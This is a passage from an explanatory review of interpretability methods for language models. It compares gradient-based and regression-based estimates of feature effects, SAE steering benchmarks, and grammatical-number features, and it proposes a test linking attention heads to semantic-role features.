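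This matters in practice because the interventions move activations in directions in which the prompts barely differ. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. Each group contained at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most 10 dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so part of the problem is the groups' small size. The gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the model itself, not from the pattern of answers.

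Their main theorem concerns the most natural way to turn an association into a prediction. Fit a line to the output as a function of the feature's score, and read off how much the output should change when an intervention changes the score. Call this predicted change $\rho$. It differs from the real first-order effect by exactly

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v^{\top}(\beta - \gamma)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})^{\top}\gamma}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(x) - \bar{u})^{\top}(\nabla F(x) - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

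Here $\bar{u}$ is the average edit and $\gamma$ is the average gradient. The vector $v$ is the typical change in the whole activation across prompts when the score changes by the same amount as under the edit. The slope from regressing the output on the whole activation is $\beta$.

The curvature term compares a slope fitted across prompts with the model's average sensitivity to small changes. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

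The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the activation change along with the feature in ordinary text, but the intervention changes only the feature. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example with two coordinates that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. In active sentences, "tiger as agent" and "tiger as subject" could be two such coordinates. An agent feature would then predict the model's answer perfectly even if the model used only the subject.

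The covariance term is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt, but it can be large for ablation. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output's sensitivity to the feature is 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Ablation changes the output by −1 on average, but multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average sensitivity of 0.1 gives only −0.1.

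A fitted line therefore predicts the effect of an edit if the response is linear, nothing else that affects the output varies with the feature, and the size of the edit does not vary with the model's sensitivity. If any of these conditions fails, the prediction can be right only if the errors cancel.

### How large the gap is

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as factual recall, arithmetic and indirect object identification (the Mary and John task). The median steering effect estimated from the gradient was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect estimated from the fitted lines. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while the fitted lines did so in 17% to 35%.

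The fitted lines scored low, even compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction, because they used only the last token. When a feature was inactive there, the lines predicted no change, which counted as an error. Averaging over all tokens mostly fixed this, but the lines still exaggerated the effects and often got the direction wrong.

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features by importance and accounts for correlations between them selected 39 features for this task.

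| Ablated feature | Size of the edit | Probability of "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.349 |
| Ranked 1st | 97.0 | 0.353 |
| Ranked 23rd | 24.2 | 0.403 |

Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer, although the edit was four times as large as the one that removed the 23rd feature. The 23rd feature had been suppressing "Turkish". The gradient-based estimates were close to both results.

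Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the aggregate results, using a rule that favoured cases where the gradient did better. It therefore illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common such gaps are. The same two features mattered less on other prompts. For "Most people in Lebanon speak", ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462.

The broader comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers steered each candidate feature by an amount equal to its highest observed activation and noted which one changed the output most per unit of steering. The gradient had ranked that feature first in 16 cases. The statistical method had done so in 3, about as many as random choice would. When the steering was five times as strong, the gradient's top-ranked feature had the largest effect in only 5 cases, because the gradient describes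 how the model responds to small changes.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, found a similar difference on reading comprehension. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B answers correctly and zeroed ten features for each. The model still got 92% of the answers exactly right when they zeroed the ten most active features, but only 51% when they chose the ten by activation multiplied by gradient. When they instead replaced influential features with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's answer at most 8% of the time. Features that are necessary for one answer may therefore not be sufficient to produce another.

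Feature splitting is another problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the best statistical scores does not give the best steering. Features close to the direction of a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding the neighbours of a good feature.

### Grammatical number

The closest worked example in grammar is *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, which tests how features for singular and plural nouns affect the verb. The researchers swapped a feature's value between sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", then compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs. Testing many verbs matters because a feature that made "are" more likely than "is" might be affecting something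 specific to "be".

If $B$ is the model's overall preference for singular verbs, the strength of a feature in the plural-to-singular direction is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{plural sentence, feature from singular}) - B(\text{plural sentence})}{B(\text{singular sentence}) - B(\text{plural sentence})}.$$

A strength of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means the model treated the plural sentence like the singular one. The singular-to-plural direction has a corresponding formula. The table gives both strengths for the most influential feature of each model's token embeddings, with the plural-to-singular direction first. In each example, the researchers changed the feature at the word in italics.

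| Beginning of the sentence | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *man* in the park | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| The *dog* that the woman sees | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| The man that the *dog* | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are strong effects for a single feature, but the effects of different features must overlap a great deal. Pythia has eight such features for the second kind of sentence, and their plural-to-singular strengths add up to 3.6, whereas separate shares of one total could add up to no more than 1.

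Almost all the influential embedding features were active on plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, was active on singular nouns. The researchers conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. If a model treated semantic roles the same way, it might have a feature for agents but none for patients, or the reverse.

The study also found a feature that affects the output but does not do the job it appears to do. Feature 961 in one of Pythia's later MLPs strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers raised its activation at the end of sentences like "The dog that the woman sees". In unedited runs, however, its activation depended on whether "woman", not "dog", was singular or plural. The model evidently wasn't using the feature to match the coming verb to "dog", although the intervention alone would have suggested that it was.

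The researchers therefore required a feature both to differ between singular and plural sentences in normal runs and to change the verb when edited. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which equals $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$, and set a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. Some features met this threshold but did not change the verb when edited, because more of Pythia's features mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

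They also found gradients less reliable than Guo and colleagues did. A gradient search picked out three features of the first MLP for sentences like "The man in the park", but only one of them for "The man that the dog". When they swapped the full values, the other two had strong effects there too. In Gemma and Llama, they found some important features only by testing all 49,152 embedding features one by one. The difference is understandable, because they swapped full values between sentences and gradients are most accurate for small changes. A search for role features could start with gradients, but it would not be safe to discard a feature just because its estimate was low.

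Grammatical number is an easier property than semantic role. The word "dogs" is plural in any sentence, so its embedding can encode number from the start, but it can't encode whether the dogs bite or get bitten, because that depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Do SAE features steer well?

The debate over whether features affect behaviour has mostly been about steering the model towards a topic. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts taken from the public labels of SAE features for Gemma 2. The two tasks were to detect a concept in a text and to make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction.

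A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
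|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This direction beat SAE features at both tasks, but a plain-language prompt asking for the concept steered the model far better than either.

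The bottom rows show more clearly that a direction can separate two kinds of text well but steer the model poorly. Choosing the SAE feature that best matched labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE scores partly reflect the labels, which a language model wrote and which often describe single words rather than broader concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features instead. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which promote particular tokens.

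Their test for an output feature multiplies its direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that it promotes most. They then run the model on the neutral beginning "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. If the best placed of these tokens has rank $r$ and probability $p$ among the $|V|$ tokens of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

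that the amplification causes. A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 of one Gemma model had an output score close to zero, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 scored 0.81 and produced coherent sentences about hair. Features that both detect and promote the same words were rare. Detection dominated in early layers and promotion in late ones.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features with low output scores.

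| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report an improvement by a factor of two to three, but that compares the last row with the first, and their own scores were already higher before filtering. The filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by only 21% in layer 31, so much of the total gain must come from other differences in the procedure. Each concept belongs to one feature, so removing a feature presumably removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 on the same model.

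Even so, the reply is right that activation patterns are a poor guide to what a feature does. But its remedy would not work for semantic roles. A feature for "the first noun is the agent" should make "tiger" more likely after one sentence and "panther" after another. Because it promotes no fixed set of tokens, it could have a low output score even if the model depended on it. Both of the reply's scores were also low in the middle layers, where a model might well combine subject and voice. Researchers have to test a role feature on sentences in which the role determines the answer.

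Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the wider dispute to comparisons that were not like for like. In a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, a difference in means scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3, but the two used different layers, so the result does not show that the SAE itself caused the lower score. In classification, SAE features looked better than a classifier on the last token's activation, but their advantage shrank when stronger alternatives were added. The survey recommends trying a probe first when predicting a known property, and a simple direction first when controlling the output. SAEs are more attractive when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for.

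### An edit that works through an unused route

An edit can also steer a model without revealing anything about how the model normally reaches its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a result in which an edit changed the answer through a part of the activation that the model normally leaves unused.

Let the first coordinate of an activation be $+1$ if the tiger is the agent and $-1$ if the panther is, and suppose that later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 in every normal sentence, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. A researcher swaps the activation's value along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ between a tiger sentence, $(1, 0)$, and a panther sentence, $(-1, 0)$. The values along $d$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edited tiger sentence becomes

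$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} - \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate was 0 in both sentences but is now −1, and the answer changes. The direction $d$ matches the role perfectly and controls the output, yet the model never used it. Keeping the SAE's error and using a naturally occurring value would not have prevented the mistake. It would help to check which components normally write to the direction and which later ones respond to it.

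### From a feature back to the heads

The two methods meet at this point, because attention heads are among the components that write features. Since the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of head $h$ to a feature with encoder weights $w_n$, at token $i$ and before the ReLU, is

$$w_n^{\top} W_O^h\, z_i^h.$$

Kissane and colleagues used direct feature attribution within a single attention layer, and this extends it to heads in all earlier layers. The same product works with $w_n$ replaced by a direction from a probe or a difference in means. To find the heads that respond to a change of role, a researcher can subtract each head's contribution in one prompt from its contribution in the other.

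A head can also influence a feature indirectly, for example by changing where a later head attends. Attribution patching estimates both direct and indirect effects if its metric is the feature's value before the ReLU at a chosen token, instead of the logit difference. If the metric were the value after the ReLU, its gradient would be zero when the feature is inactive in the clean run. Every head would then get an estimate of zero, including one that switches the feature on in the other prompt. The heads with the largest estimates still need to be checked by actually patching them.

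Even a confirmed link shows only that the head affects the feature. The head may also write other things, and the model's answer may depend on those.

### A joint test for semantic roles

A full test has to show that the head affects the feature and that the feature affects the answer. It could use a candidate head, a candidate feature for "tiger as agent" in a later layer, and prompts that end with "The animal that threw the punch was the".

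1. Run the prompt that begins with "The tiger punched the panther" and save the head's output at the tokens of the second sentence.
2. Patch this output into the prompt that begins with "The panther punched the tiger", and record both the feature's activation at the last token and the logit difference between "tiger" and "panther".
3. Repeat the patch, but hold the feature at its value from the unpatched run.
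4. Leave the head alone and set the feature to the value that it had in step 2.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Run | Feature | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | −3.0 |
| Head patched | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Head patched, feature held | 0 | −2.5 |
| Feature set to 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Patching the head raises the logit difference by 2.5. With the feature held, the rise is only 0.5, so the share of the head's effect that depends on the feature is

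$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{held}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{unchanged}}} = \frac{-0.5 - (-2.5)}{-0.5 - (-3.0)} = 0.8.$$

Setting the feature by itself produces a rise of 2.0, which agrees with this. If there had been no rise, the feature might have been necessary for the head's effect but not sufficient.

So far, the head and the feature could both be tracking the subject. Checking this requires applying the same patch to the passive prompts, as in the single-head test.

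| First sentence of the patched prompt | Agent feature | Subject feature | Answer if the model uses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panther punched the tiger. | rises | rises | shifts to "tiger" |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | rises | no change | shifts to "tiger" |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | no change | rises | no shift |

A feature that only promotes the word "tiger" would behave like the agent feature in this table. The researcher could distinguish the two by asking in every prompt which animal was punched. When the head is then patched into "The panther punched the tiger", "tiger as agent" should still rise, but a feature that only promotes "tiger" should not.

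The usual controls for heads and features apply here too. We shouldn't expect a tiger feature to work for a wolf, so the researcher would also have to find the corresponding features for other animals and check whether the same head writes them.

No study appears to have run this test for agent and patient. Researchers studying grammatical number came closest. They swapped a plural feature at the subject and measured how much of the normal singular-plural difference this produced in a later attention feature at the last token. In one case, making the plural subject singular produced 75% of the difference. They also held the features in between at their normal values to separate direct from indirect links. However, they intervened on features rather than single heads, and the behaviour they studied was agreement. Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits link features in a similar way,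 also for agreement.

A failed test would be harder to interpret than a successful one. If the feature rose but the answer stayed the same, the feature could be a by-product, but self-repair or a second copy of the role could also have hidden its effect. Changing several heads or features together would help distinguish these cases.
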